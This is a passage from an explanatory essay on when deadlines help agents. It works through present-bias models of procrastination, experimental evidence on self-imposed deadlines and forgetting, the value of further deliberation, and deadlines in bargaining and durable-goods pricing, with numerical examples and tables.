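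Even a small bias can cause this kind of harm. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes today and 10% longer for each week of delay, and β is 0.9. Each week, the naive agent finds that waiting makes the job feel 1% shorter. If the deadline is ten weeks away, he waits all ten and spends 259 minutes. A sophisticated agent with the same bias spends at most 110 minutes, because she won't wait if she foresees a delay of two weeks or more. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a general version of this contrast for jobs whose costs come before their benefits.

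### Deadlines that delay the work, and deadlines on treats

A deadline can also help by making somebody act later. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 on either of the other days, and the sport she would miss is worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Saturday is best, with a net value of 10. But a sophisticated student with a β of 0.5 knows that on Saturday she would put the paper off until Sunday, so she writes it on Friday for a net value of 9. If the paper were due on Saturday night, she could wait until Saturday, knowing she would write it then. On Friday she would want that deadline, because waiting for Saturday would then feel worth 5, compared with 3 for writing at once.

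For pleasant activities, present bias makes people act too soon rather than too late. Suppose the employee has a free ticket for one of the four films and no report to write. The consistent agent waits for the film worth 13. The naive agent gives in on the third Saturday and sees the one worth 8. The sophisticated agent expects to give in later, so she sees no point in holding out and takes the film worth 3. Making the ticket expire a week earlier doesn't help either of the biased agents. The sophisticated agent still sees the film worth 3, and the naive agent gives in a week sooner and sees the one worth 5. They need the opposite of a deadline, a rule against using the ticket early.

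### When every day is a fresh draw

In these examples, the agent knows in advance how the costs will change. But people often wait because they don't know, and hope that tomorrow will be a better day for the job. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study an agent whose payoff from doing the task is drawn independently each day from the same distribution. They prove that every self then prefers a later deadline, so the agent would pay nothing for an earlier one, however badly it procrastinates. This holds for any β and δ, and for naive, sophisticated and partly naive agents.

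Suppose a job takes between 0 and 100 minutes, with every length equally likely, and the agent learns each morning how long it would take that day. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1. On the last day the job takes 50 minutes on average, which feels like 25 from the day before. A sophisticated agent with two days left therefore does the job on the first day if it takes less than 25 minutes.

Now suppose she has one more day at the beginning. If she waits today, she may do the job tomorrow, in which case it takes less than 25 minutes and feels like half of that from today. Or she may wait again tomorrow, in which case the remaining work feels like 25 minutes to her today, just as it will tomorrow. The average therefore can't be more than 25 minutes, and it is in fact 20.3. The same reasoning works for every extra day, so more time never makes waiting look worse.

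Heidhues and Strack need a different argument when the task is a pleasure. The agent's future selves are then too eager to do it, so her earlier selves are glad whenever a later one chooses to wait. A later deadline gives a future self one more chance to wait, which makes the self before her more patient too, and so on back to the first day. The full proof also covers tasks that may turn out to be either a burden or a pleasure.

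We can also calculate how long the job takes each agent on average.

| Days allowed | Consistent | Sophisticated | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 40.6 |
| 3 | 30.5 | 34.4 | 34.8 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 26.6 | 27.5 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 17.2 | 18.7 |

The biased agents always do worse than the consistent one, but they all do better with more time. The theorem covers only what the naive agent expects, and he is too optimistic. In this example he actually gains from a later deadline, because he never accepts a cost higher than what waiting would bring him. He is too choosy, but that hurts him less than losing a day's draw would.

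The same theorem implies that agents become more likely to act as the deadline approaches, whether or not they are biased. A last-minute rush is therefore poor evidence of procrastination. Heidhues and Strack compare two people with ten days to pay a parking fine. One is consistent, and the other has a β of 0.7 and a different distribution of daily costs. Their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than one percentage point, and on the last day both are just above 50%.

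### When delay makes things worse

The theorem depends on the draws coming from the same distribution every day. Heidhues and Strack give a counterexample in which a task costs 0.9 on day 1, 1 on day 2 and 1.5 on day 3, and β is again 0.5. With a deadline on day 2, a sophisticated agent waits on day 1, because the day-2 cost of 1 feels like 0.5 beforehand. With a deadline on day 3, she would also wait on day 2, because the day-3 cost of 1.5 feels like 0.75 beforehand. She foresees this on day 1 but still waits, because 0.75 is less than 0.9. The extra day makes her worse off even by her day-1 preferences, and she would give something up on day 1 to remove it.

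Many of the jobs people put off are like this. Suppose mending a leaking roof costs 10 on any day, but each day of delay adds 1 to a bill for damage that arrives later. With β at 0.5, a naive owner compares 10 now with 11 tomorrow, which feels like 5.5, so he waits. He makes the same comparison every day, and if he has a deadline on day 30, he mends the roof that day at a total cost of 39. A sophisticated owner with the same deadline, who acts when she is indifferent, mends it on day 10 for 19. On day 1 she would accept a deadline on day 2, because its total of 11 feels like 5.5, while the total of 19 feels like 9.5. A deadline on day 1 would be better in the long run, but she would refuse it on day 1 because mending the roof immediately feels like 10.

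*Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2021) models a task whose cost drifts up and down at random in continuous time. A high cost now makes a high cost soon afterwards more likely, which is not true of fresh draws. The reward arrives shortly after the agent finishes. The paper concentrates on an extreme form of present bias, in which "now" lasts only an instant.

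Without a deadline, the consistent agent does the task as soon as the cost falls to a fixed level. The sophisticated agent waits for a lower fixed level, as if the reward were only β times as large. The naive agent never does the task unless the cost falls to zero. At every instant he believes he is about to become consistent, so waiting a moment longer always seems better. With a deadline, he waits until the last possible moment and does the task if the cost is no more than β times the reward. In the long run, any deadline is therefore better for him than none, as long as the cost might be low enough on the day. He is like the man who never opened his wine, except that here an optimal policy exists and he fails to follow it.

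Hyndman and Bisin prove that neither the consistent agent nor the naive one ever sets itself an earlier deadline. They couldn't solve the sophisticated agent's choice exactly, so they calculated it for about 11,800 combinations of assumptions. She chose a deadline in the first twentieth of the available time in 43% of them, and one at or very near the end in 56%, which nearly always meant no extra deadline. She chose something in between in fewer than 1%. An immediate deadline gets the task done but removes the chance that the cost will fall. A deadline halfway through mostly makes the last-minute rush happen earlier.

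She sets a deadline more often when she is more impatient in the ordinary sense, and less often when costs vary a lot, because waiting is then more likely to produce a low one. The gains are usually modest, even for an agent who fits the model perfectly and chooses the best possible date. When a deadline was worth setting, it raised her expected payoff by a median of 3.5%, and by more than about 10% in only a tenth of cases.

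### Wanting a deadline and gaining from one

In these models, the agent who would gain most from a deadline often sees no need for one. The naive owner of the leaking roof would save 29 by mending it on day 1, but he would pay nothing for a deadline because he expects to mend it tomorrow. Letting people choose their own deadlines would therefore not help him.

*Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control* (Christensen and Murooka, 2019) explains why an agent that puts things off may not learn from experience. In its model, the agent can find out exactly how biased it is by spending one period doing so. It may put this off as it does the task itself, because it overestimates the chance that it will soon do both. With the beta-delta form of bias, this happens only if finding out takes some effort beyond the period spent. With other forms, in which future selves also disagree with one another,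 it can happen even without that extra effort. The paper contrasts this with S. Nageeb Ali's result that agents do learn if they can use flexible commitment and automatically update their beliefs.

Procrastinators may also not want commitment because they have no bias towards the present. Kosowsky (2024), in *Reinterpreting Delay and Procrastination*, describes an agent that wrongly believes it is eager to do something. When no opportunity appeals to it, it blames bad luck and waits for a better one. Its preferences are consistent, so it sees no need to constrain its later selves, but a deadline could still stop it from waiting for a moment that is unlikely to come.

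People can also want deadlines that don't help them. This is harder to show in theory, because a sophisticated agent by definition predicts its own behaviour correctly. The evidence comes from experiments.

### Deadlines that people set themselves

Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, studied 99 professionals who had to write three short papers for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 48 in one section had to hand in a paper at the end of each third of the course. The 51 in the other section chose their own deadlines. Both sections faced a 1% penalty for each day late. The instructor gave no feedback before the end of the course, so nobody could get it sooner by submitting early. Only 27% of those who chose their own deadlines picked the last day for all three papers. This group's deadlines averaged 42, 26 and 10 days before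 the end of the course.

These choices are good evidence that people want deadlines. In an earlier pilot study, students with only one paper to write set its deadline almost 42 days before the end, so a wish to spread the work evenly can't fully explain the choices. Heidhues and Strack note that if such students have beta-delta preferences, they must expect conditions to change during the term. That is plausible, since other coursework tends to pile up towards the end.

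The evidence that the deadlines worked is weaker. The section with fixed dates averaged 88.8 on the papers, compared with 85.7 for the section whose students chose their own. It also did better on a final project, by 86 to 77. But Ariely and Wertenbroch assigned whole sections to the two conditions, so any other difference between the sections could have affected the grades. The comparison suggests that imposed dates were better than chosen ones, but because every student had deadlines, it doesn't show whether either was better than a single date at the end.

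Their proofreading study randomly assigned its 60 students to three groups, including one with only a final deadline. That group found fewer errors than the group that set its own deadlines. But the study failed to replicate. Hyndman and Bisin's June 2024 manuscript, which covers 120 participants, reports the ratio of the variation between the three groups to the variation within them. For the number of errors found, the ratio was 0.2, compared with 19 in the original data. It would have had to exceed 3 to be statistically significant.

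Hyndman and Bisin also found that the original data lack some patterns one would expect. In the replication, people who found many errors in one text found many in the others, with correlations of at least 0.82. In the original, only one of the nine corresponding correlations was significant. All 60 original participants submitted all three texts, whereas 51 of the 120 in the replication didn't submit even the first. The replication took place online, paid twice as much and came more than twenty years after the original. But an effect that disappears after such small changes isn't a sound basis for advice about deadlines in general.

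*Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2014) describes an earlier experiment that the same two economists ran with students. Many students wanted to set themselves deadlines, but the deadlines didn't appear to raise the number of tasks they completed. Unlike the proofreaders, these students got no credit for partial work and couldn't submit anything late. In a later summary, Hyndman and Bisin report that students with deadlines did worse. They think the students left the work until shortly before the deadline and then found it harder than they had expected.

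If that is right, the students correctly saw that they tended to put things off, but they were overconfident about the task. A hard deadline is risky for such students because it takes away the spare time that would have made up for their overconfidence. When students had to do the same task three times in two weeks, they seemed to manage without deadlines, which Hyndman and Bisin (2021) attribute to the students' self-control.

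### Forgetting

Somebody who puts off a job may also forget it, which can have much the same results as present bias. A person who expects to remember will wait for a convenient day, and a longer deadline gives him more time to forget. Someone who knows his memory is bad can do the job at once or set a reminder. So forgetters can also be naive or sophisticated, and a short deadline mainly helps the naive ones.

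Reminders are one way to tell forgetting from present bias, because they help a forgetful person but don't remove a preference for doing the job later. *The Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion* (Knowles, Servátka and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Dmitry Taubinsky in which people had either two or 21 days to complete a survey. The completion rate was 59% with the short deadline and 42% with the long one. Reminders raised these rates by 15 and 31 percentage points, to about 74% and 73%. This removed the short deadline's advantage, which suggests that people with the long deadline had done worse mostly because they forgot. But a reminder may also prompt somebody who remembers the survey and keeps putting it off, so the result doesn't rule out present bias.

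Knowles and colleagues ran their own experiment to find out what happens when there is no deadline. They wrote to 3,276 people on the New Zealand electoral roll and offered to give $10 to charity for each person who completed a five-minute online survey. A third of the letters gave people about a week to respond, a third gave them about a month, and the rest mentioned no deadline.

| Deadline in the letter | Responses | Response rate | Responses in the first three days |
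|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 70 | 6.6% | 34 |
| One month | 59 | 5.5% | 21 |
| None | 89 | 8.3% | 41 |

People with no deadline responded most often and those with a month responded least, and the difference between these two groups is reasonably clear. The response rates for a week and a month differ by about one percentage point, with a margin of error of about two points in a simple comparison. Knowles and colleagues count this difference as significant, but their calculation groups the data into only three mailings, which is very few for the method they use. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a month-long deadline can do harm than that a week-long deadline is better than a month-long one.

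Taubinsky's theory of forgetting predicts this ranking. A week is short enough for people to remember, and with unlimited time they will eventually be reminded by something. But the theory also implies that many responses without a deadline should come late, and only three came after the first month. Most of the difference between no deadline and a one-month deadline arose in the first three days, before people had much time to forget. Knowles and colleagues suggest that people took the one-month deadline as permission to procrastinate. If so, the deadline mattered partly because people inferred from it that the survey wasn't urgent.

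Present bias doesn't fully explain the results either. It can explain why people with a month respond less than people with a week, but not why those with no deadline respond most. In an earlier experiment by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, students with no deadline responded least. Tversky and Shafir offered students $5 for a long questionnaire, and 60% returned it when they had five days, 42% when they had three weeks and 25% when they had no deadline. Knowles and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because people interpret the absence of a deadline differently when the money goes to charity, or because the letter lying about the house served as a reminder.

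Forgetting may also have affected the proofreading replication. Of the 51 people who never submitted the first text, 19 didn't log in again after the opening session, and the other 32 did so at least once. Any of them could have collected another $5 with about 30 clicks, by going through the pages and submitting nothing. Hyndman and Bisin wonder whether some meant to come back to the task later and never did. Both a naive procrastinator and someone who forgot would behave this way. The experiment varied the deadlines but not the reminders, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

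## Deadlines on thinking

A person who neither forgets a job nor puts it off can still spend too long deciding how to do it. The house seller paid for every offer he saw, but he needed no time to work out which to accept. Real agents need time to think, and they could use that time for something else. The statistician I. J. Good therefore distinguished two kinds of rationality, as Russell and Subramanian recount. An agent with "type I" rationality maximizes expected utility as if deliberation used no resources, while one with "type II" rationality also takes those resources into account.

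### What a further calculation is worth

Suppose a shop owner has to choose between two suppliers. She expects supplier A to bring her £1,000 and supplier B £800. She could work out exactly what B is worth by spending half an hour with its price list, and the answer is equally likely to be £400 or £1,200. If it is £400, she stays with A and gains nothing. If it is £1,200, she switches and gains £200. The calculation therefore gains her £100 on average. If half an hour of her time is worth £30, the calculation has a net value of £70, so she should do it.

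In general, the net value of a calculation is

E[value of the option she chooses afterwards] − value of the option she would choose now − cost of the time,

where E means the expected value. If B could only be worth £700 or £900, she would choose A whatever she found, so the same half hour would lose her £30. Thinking improves a choice only if it might change it.

This suggests the rule that an agent should keep thinking while the net value of thinking is positive. *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks* (Breese and Horvitz, 1990) applies a version of this rule to a program that calculates probabilities. The program can first spend time rearranging the problem so that the main calculation runs faster. At each step it compares the expected value of starting the main calculation now with that of rearranging for a little longer, and it starts when more rearranging has no expected gain.

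Looking only one step ahead can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose B's value is the sum of two parts, each equally likely to be £200 or £600, and finding the value of each part takes a separate calculation costing £20. The first calculation can at best raise B's expected value to equal A's, so on its own it isn't worth doing. But if the first part turns out to be £600, the second calculation improves her choice by £100 on average. The plan "do the first, and do the second if the first gives £600" therefore improves her choice by £50 on average and costs £30 on average. The correct rule is to continue as long as some plan for further thinking has a positive net value.

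An agent that follows the correct rule perfectly gains nothing from a time limit. Its policies now cover what to calculate as well as what to choose, but the subset proof still applies because every policy that finishes within the limit is also available without a limit. If the shop owner has to decide within 20 minutes, she can't finish her half-hour calculation and loses its net value of £70.

### Thinking about how long to think

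To follow the rule, the shop owner has to estimate what a calculation is worth before she does it. That estimate also takes time and thought, as does deciding whether the estimate is worth making, and so on without end.

Good's example was chess, where a type II rational player examines whichever lines of play lead to the best choice of move within the time available. Russell and Subramanian object that working out which lines to examine may take an enormous amount of computation, and that deciding what to think about is often harder than the original problem. Breese and Horvitz likewise warn that the effort of deciding whether to continue may outweigh the benefit. To reduce this effort, they ran their methods in advance on many randomly generated problems and recorded how much extra time tended to help, so that the program could use the records instead of working everything out afresh.

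The regress means an agent can waste time and still be doing as well as it can. Suppose half of the shop owner's decisions are like the one in which a £30 calculation improves the result by £100 on average, and in the other half the calculation is useless. If she always calculates, she gains an average of £20 per decision. If she first checks whether calculating is worthwhile, and calculates only when it is, she gains an average of £35 less the cost of checking. So checking pays only if it costs less than £15. If it costs £20, she does best to calculate every time, even though half of her calculations are useless.

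Most agents avoid the regress by using rules of thumb. Many chess programs, for example, limit how far ahead they look. The economist Herbert Simon studied "satisficing", which means thinking until you find an option that meets a standard you set beforehand. A time limit can help a satisficer whose standard is too high for the same reason it can help the house seller who held out for 0.98.

### Choices between nearly equal options

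Another natural rule of thumb is to think until you feel sure. This takes longest when two options are nearly equal, which is also when choosing the wrong one matters least.

Krajbich, Oud and Fehr (2014), in *Benefits of Neuroeconomic Modeling*, found that people consistently spent too much time choosing between options they valued almost equally, and that a simple intervention made them better off. Oud (2015), in *Data from: Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, describes two follow-up studies in which participants made a series of choices under time pressure, some with more at stake than others. The coarse benchmark for good timing was that people should spend more time on choices where picking the best option brings a larger reward. Participants instead spent longer on the choices with less at stake, and they earned more when the experimenters cut them off for taking too long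 over a choice. Oud concludes that "organisms systematically spend their valuable time in an inefficient way", and that a cut-off is a possible remedy.

A made-up example shows how a cut-off can have this effect. A person has five minutes in total to go through 100 pairs of snacks and choose one from each, and a coin toss settles any pair she doesn't reach. In half of the pairs, one snack is worth £1 more to her than the other, and in the rest the difference is 10p. She can't tell beforehand which kind of pair she has. Each second of thought gives her one hint, which favours the better snack 90% of the time if the difference is £1 and 55% of the time if it is 10p. She chooses a snack once it is three hints ahead.

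With a £1 difference she takes 3.7 seconds on average and is almost always right. With a 10p difference she takes 8.8 seconds and is right 65% of the time. So she spends about 70% of her time on the close pairs, where thinking gains her only 1.5p per pair over a coin toss, compared with 50p on the other pairs.

| Rule | Pairs she reaches | Gain over tossing a coin for every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until one snack is three hints ahead | about 48 | about £12 |
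| The same, but an experimenter makes her choose after three seconds | 100 | £24 |
| Choose when the first two hints agree, otherwise take a third and go with the majority | 100 | £24 |
| The same, but an experimenter makes her choose after two seconds | 100 | £20 |

The cut-off after three seconds doubles her gain. But she could have gained as much without it by using the rule in the third row, which also leaves her about a minute to spare on average. The rule saves time because once two hints agree, a third can't change the majority.

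Her mistake is ignoring what else she could do with the time. Suppose she has had four hints about a pair, two favouring each snack. The probability that this is a close pair has then risen from 50% to 88%. One more hint would improve her choice by about 5p on average, while the first hint on a new pair would be worth about 20p. So if she is short of time, she should toss a coin and move on to the next pair.

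The abstract of *Optimal Allocation of Time in Risky Choices under Opportunity Costs* summarizes the theory behind this. If people know beforehand how much better one option is than the other, they should require the same amount of evidence however long they have been thinking. If they don't know, they should require less evidence as time passes, because a long period of indecision suggests that the options are nearly equal. The best policy in the second case therefore already includes something like a deadline.

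### Whether the timing was really a mistake

Slow decisions about unimportant things don't prove that people use their time badly. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018), in *Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Cost of Time*, argue that rational people may take longer over decisions with small stakes, and may also make more mistakes when they take longer. The snack example shows both patterns. Someone who follows the sensible rule in the third row spends an average of 2.5 seconds on a close pair and 2.2 seconds on the others. She is wrong in 36% of the choices that take her three seconds, but in only 16% of those that take two. She takes longer over the close pairs because she can't recognise them until she has thought about them.

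The increase in earnings is better evidence than the decision times. In the example, a cut-off raises the gain from £12 to £24 for the person with the poor rule, but lowers it from £24 to £20 for the person with the sensible rule. Other explanations for a deadline's benefit are less likely here than in most studies, because participants could have chosen sooner without the cut-off, nobody was bargaining with them, and they had no chance to forget the task. If the cut-off only ended their deliberation, and they cared only about earnings, their policy without it was not optimal.

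Both of those assumptions could be false. People may infer from a cut-off how fast the experimenters think they should go. If the experimenters chose it using knowledge that participants lacked, such as how quickly the rewards from further thought fall, even a perfect planner could have learned something from it. The cut-off might also make people more alert, and so think better per second. They would then also make better use of their time on high-stakes choices, whereas a change in timing alone would save time mainly on low-stakes ones.

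Time pressure can also change what people pay attention to. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* discusses a study in which Lindner and Rose found less present bias under time pressure. They attributed this to participants paying more attention to the size of payments and less to their timing. If a cut-off also changes what people pay attention to, it may improve their choices without correcting a mistake about when to stop.

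Practice is another possible explanation. In a decision task in *Preregistration in diverse contexts*, participants moved closer to the optimal amount of caution as they gained experience. An experiment that introduced the cut-off only in later rounds would therefore need a comparison group that practised for as long without it. The same task gave strong evidence that people were too cautious, whether each block lasted a fixed time or contained a fixed number of decisions. So a limit on the total time doesn't necessarily stop people from spending too much of it on each decision.

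Earnings may also omit part of what people care about. Somebody who dislikes being rushed might accept lower earnings for a calmer session, so the cut-off could make her richer but worse off. Bhui proposes a test of optimal deliberation that allows for such differences. It checks whether one consistent value of time could explain how long a person takes as the task changes, without assuming what that value is. In online experiments using this kind of test, nearly half of the participants did not seem to respond optimally to changes in difficulty, and most did not seem to respond to changes in the money at stake. Personal tastes are therefore unlikely to explain all of the apparent inefficiency in how people time their decisions, though these experiments used perceptual judgements instead of choices between goods.

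### The best program for a given machine

Even if the participants' timing was inefficient, they may not have been able to do better unaided. Russell and Subramanian take an agent's limitations into account by calling it "bounded-optimal" if its program achieves the highest expected utility of any its machine can run, averaged over the situations it may face. The standard applies to the program as a whole, so a bounded-optimal agent doesn't need to choose the best action, or even think for the best amount of time, in every case.

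This avoids the regress because the agent doesn't have to work out its own best program. The designer can do that beforehand, or the agent can improve its program through experience. A bounded-optimal program also always exists under their definition. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of chess programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results.

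The best program depends on the time available. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent knows it has seven seconds, it should run the slowest. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds, the slowest procedure on its own has an expected value of only 0.21, because the agent often has no answer when time runs out. The five-second procedure has an expected value of 0.25.

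Suppose a machine does better when somebody forces it to answer within four seconds. If it has a clock it can check without using computing time, and enough memory for one more instruction, it could have run the program "do the same as before, but answer within four seconds". That program would have done just as well without the outside limit, so the original program was not bounded-optimal.

If the machine has no clock, however, it can't run that program, so even the best program it can run may gain from the limit. The subset proof doesn't apply, because the policy of stopping after four seconds wasn't available without the limit. The same is true, to a lesser extent, if the machine has a clock but has to interrupt its thinking to check it.

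People who are cut off in an experiment may be in either position. They can decide to hurry, but keeping track of the seconds while comparing two options takes some attention. An experiment could test this by explaining the time limit to participants and letting them apply it themselves. If they then earned as much as people whom the experimenters cut off, the better policy had been within their abilities, and at most they had lacked the idea. If they earned less, part of the benefit of being cut off probably came from the experimenters' timer.

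Evans, Bennett and Brown (2018), in *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, point out that most studies finding people too cautious gave them decisions in quick succession, which rewards haste. When they used a slower task, in which the optimal strategy was quite cautious, they did not find this excess caution. A habit of careful thought may therefore work well for everyday decisions and badly in an experiment that rewards speed. If a cut-off raises earnings in such an experiment, the habit isn't the best one for that task, but a person who has to use one habit everywhere might still be right to keep it.

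## Negotiation: deadlines that change what the other side does

The experimenters cut off people who were making decisions alone. In a negotiation, a deadline can also change what the other side will accept, so it can help someone whose policy was already optimal.

The standard example is a game in which two people, Ann and Ben, divide a pie of size 1. Ann proposes a division first. If Ben refuses, he makes a proposal in the next round, and they take turns until one of them accepts. Both are impatient, so each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by 0.9. In 1972 the economist Ingolf Ståhl studied this kind of game with a fixed number of rounds, and in 1982 Ariel Rubinstein solved the version with no last round.

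Suppose first that there is a deadline, and that both sides get nothing if they haven't agreed by the end of the last round. We can work backwards from that round.

- With one round left, Ben gets nothing if he refuses, so Ann can keep the whole pie. Her share is 1.
- With two rounds left, Ben can refuse and take the whole pie in the last round, which is worth 0.9 to him now. Ann has to give him 0.9, so she keeps 0.10.
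- With three rounds left, Ben would be the first of two proposers if he refused. He would keep 0.10, worth 0.09 now, so Ann gives him 0.09 and keeps 0.91.
- With four rounds left, refusing would bring Ben 0.91 a round later, worth 0.819 now, so Ann keeps 0.181.

With no deadline, a refusal puts Ben where Ann was at the start. If the first proposer's share is x, refusing is worth 0.9x to Ben, so Ann keeps x = 1 − 0.9x, which gives x = 1/1.9 ≈ 0.526.

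| Rounds allowed | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.910 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.181 | 0.819 |
| 10 | 0.343 | 0.657 |
| 11 | 0.691 | 0.309 |

The advantage goes to whoever would make the last proposal, so an odd number of rounds helps Ann and an even number helps Ben. This advantage shrinks as the deadline gets later. In every row they agree in the first round, so none of the pie is lost, and one player's gain from the deadline is the other's loss. Damiano, Li and Suen (2012), in *Optimal deadlines for agreements*, also note that the deadline in Ståhl's game affects the players' demands even though they never reach it.

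Ann's policy was already optimal before the deadline existed. In a game, a policy is optimal if it is a best response, meaning that the player can't do better given the other player's policy. If Ann had demanded 0.91 with no deadline, Ben would have refused and offered her 0.474 in the next round. That offer would have been worth 0.426 to her, less than the 0.526 she could get at once. A limit of three rounds raises her share by 0.384, but only because Ben changes his policy. If he still refused anything below 0.474, the limit would gain Ann nothing. He now accepts less because refusing is worth only 0.09 to him. The subset proof assumed that other people's expectations stay fixed, but the limit changes Ben's.

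Ann wouldn't need the deadline if she could bind herself, before the game and in front of Ben, to refuse any share below 0.91. Ben would then do best to accept 0.09.

Real people refuse some offers that Ben would accept. In single-round experiments, many turn down a share as small as a tenth even though they get nothing instead, so the figures in the table overstate what a last proposal is worth.

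### Losing options where the other side can see

The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of self-binding central to the theory of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that a bargainer can gain strength by losing options, as long as the other side can see that they are gone. One of his examples is a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price.

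Suppose the house is worth £200,000 to the buyer, and the seller would accept anything above £160,000. Both know that any price in between would suit them both. The buyer now signs a contract under which he forfeits £50,000 if he pays more than £161,000. A price of £170,000 would then cost him £220,000, so he would rather not buy. The seller can see this, and her best choice is to take £161,000. The buyer is better off because he made every higher price worse for himself.

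The trick fails if the seller doesn't hear about the contract before she settles her position, or if she thinks the third party would quietly release him. It also fails if she has signed a similar contract that stops her from accepting less than £190,000. Then there is no price both can accept, and they lose a deal worth £40,000 between them.

A deadline can have the same effect as the buyer's contract. If a negotiator's authority runs out after her next offer, she can't improve it later, so the other side has to treat it as final. This is the one-round row of the table. But if her authority runs out just after the other side's next offer, she has to accept that offer or walk away. So a bargainer who wants a deadline should care about which side makes the last offer before it, perhaps more than about the date.

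A bargainer can also put a deadline on a single offer, as when an employer gives an applicant until Friday to reply. *Ultimatum Deadlines* models how long that deadline should be. If the proposer knows everything the responder knows, the best deadline is the shortest one the responder would accept. If the proposer is unsure about the responder's situation, a longer deadline is better, unless the uncertainty is very large. In the paper's experiment, responders on average set the shortest deadline they would accept at the level that maximized their expected payoff, while proposers tended to set deadlines that were too short, which can lose them the deal.

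### The seller who undercuts herself

An agent's own later choices can spoil her bargain. The economist Ronald Coase described this problem in 1972 for a seller who is the only supplier of a durable good. Once she has sold to the people who will pay most, she has a reason to cut the price for everyone else. Buyers expect this, so they wait for the lower price.

Suppose a hundred people each want one copy of a machine that costs nothing to make, and they value it at amounts spread evenly between £0 and £100. If the seller can sell on only one day, she should charge £50. Half of the people buy, and she takes £2,500.

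Now she can sell every day with no end date, and a day's delay again multiplies everybody's payoffs by 0.9. If she sold to everyone who values the machine above £50 on the first day, she would then do best to charge the remaining buyers much less. Suppose buyers expect her to charge £25 on the second day. Somebody who values the machine at £60 gains £10 by buying today and £35 by buying tomorrow, which is worth £31.50 now. He waits, and so do most of the others, so she can't get £50.

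In the standard solution, in which buyers respond only to the current price, she starts at about £24 and sells to the people who value the machine at more than £76. The next day she charges about £18, and so on down. A buyer at £76 gains £52 by buying on the first day and the same by waiting, once we count the cost of delay. Write s for the square root of 1 minus the discount factor. The first price is then

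£100 × s/(1 + s),

and her total takings, discounted to the first day, are half that amount for each of the hundred people. With a discount factor of 0.9 they come to about £1,200. If she changes the price so often that the factor between changes is 0.99, the first price falls to £9 and her takings to about £450. Coase's conclusion was that a seller who can change her price fast enough ends up with almost no profit, even though she has no competitors.

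A credible last day of sale therefore helps her greatly. A one-day sale brings in £2,500, and even a two-day sale brings in about £2,330. Without a deadline, she was choosing the best price each day, given what buyers expected her to do next. She had no better policy available, because she could get £50 only by convincing buyers that she wouldn't lower the price later, and when the time came she would have wanted to lower it.

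She wants as much money as possible on every day, so her preferences don't change as a procrastinator's do. A later price cut brings in new buyers, but it also discourages people who expect it from buying earlier. By the time she makes the cut, those people have already decided, so only the new buyers still matter to her.

The buyers as a group lose more from the deadline than the seller gains. Their gains, also discounted to the first day, fall from about £3,200 to £1,250, because half of them never get a machine.

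All this depends on buyers believing that the last day is final. A shop that holds a closing-down sale every spring has no real deadline, and its customers will learn to wait. The seller could get a similar result by destroying her tools in public after the first day, or by promising earlier customers a refund if she cuts the price. The refund promise makes a later cut expensive, so buyers can believe she will keep her first price.

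### When delay helps people agree

In these examples, one side's gain is the other side's loss. A deadline can also make both sides better off on average, and Damiano and colleagues work out when. In their model, two parties disagree partly because their interests differ and partly because each knows something the other doesn't. One of their examples is two firms that have to agree on a common technical standard.

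Suppose a good standard is worth £4 million to each firm and a poor one £2 million. A firm gets another £1 million if the two firms choose the standard it developed. Each firm knows whether its own standard is good but can't prove it, and at most one of the two standards is good. Either firm can concede at any moment. Every month without agreement costs each firm £0.1 million, and if they reach the deadline without agreeing, they toss a coin. Neither firm can pay the other to concede.

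A firm with a good standard always holds out. A firm with a poor standard would rather adopt its rival's if that one is good, because it would gain £4 million that way and only £3 million with its own. If both standards are poor, it would rather have its own. Suppose it starts out 60% confident that its rival's standard is poor too.

If the firms have to decide at once, this one won't concede. Conceding to a good standard gains it half a million, because it gets £4 million instead of the £3.5 million it could expect from a coin toss. Conceding to a poor one costs it half a million on average. It will therefore concede at a deadline only if it thinks the rival's standard is at least as likely to be good as poor. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the standard is poor, so it holds out, and the coin toss selects the worse standard half the time, even when a good one was available.

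Delay can change this, because holding out is expensive and a firm with a good standard has more to gain from it. A firm with a poor standard pays £0.1 million a month to wait and wins an extra £1 million if the rival gives in. It is indifferent between waiting and conceding if the rival has a one-in-ten chance of conceding each month. Only a firm with a poor standard ever concedes, and there is a 60% chance that the rival's standard is poor. So in equilibrium, firms with poor standards concede at random, starting at a rate of one sixth per month. Damiano and colleagues call this the concession phase. As months pass without a concession, a firm with a poor standard becomes more confident that the rival's is good, and its rate of conceding rises.

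As the deadline approaches, concessions stop. A firm that gives in now loses its chance in the coin toss, and it no longer has to wait long for the toss. What happens at the deadline depends on how far confidence has fallen by then:

- If firms with poor standards are still more than 50% confident that the rival's standard is poor, they hold out to the end and the coin decides. The paper calls this a deadlock.
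- If their confidence is below 50%, they hold out until the last moment and then concede. The paper calls this stalling.

Extending the deadline is good for the firms in the first case, as long as it already leaves time for a concession phase, because the extra time produces concessions that would otherwise never come. It is bad for them in the second case, because the concession was coming anyway and they pay for a longer wait. The best positive deadline is therefore the shortest one that gets firms with poor standards to concede at the end. The paper's formula for it is

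(β/κ) × [γ\*/2 + ln((1 − γ\*)/(1 − γ₀))],

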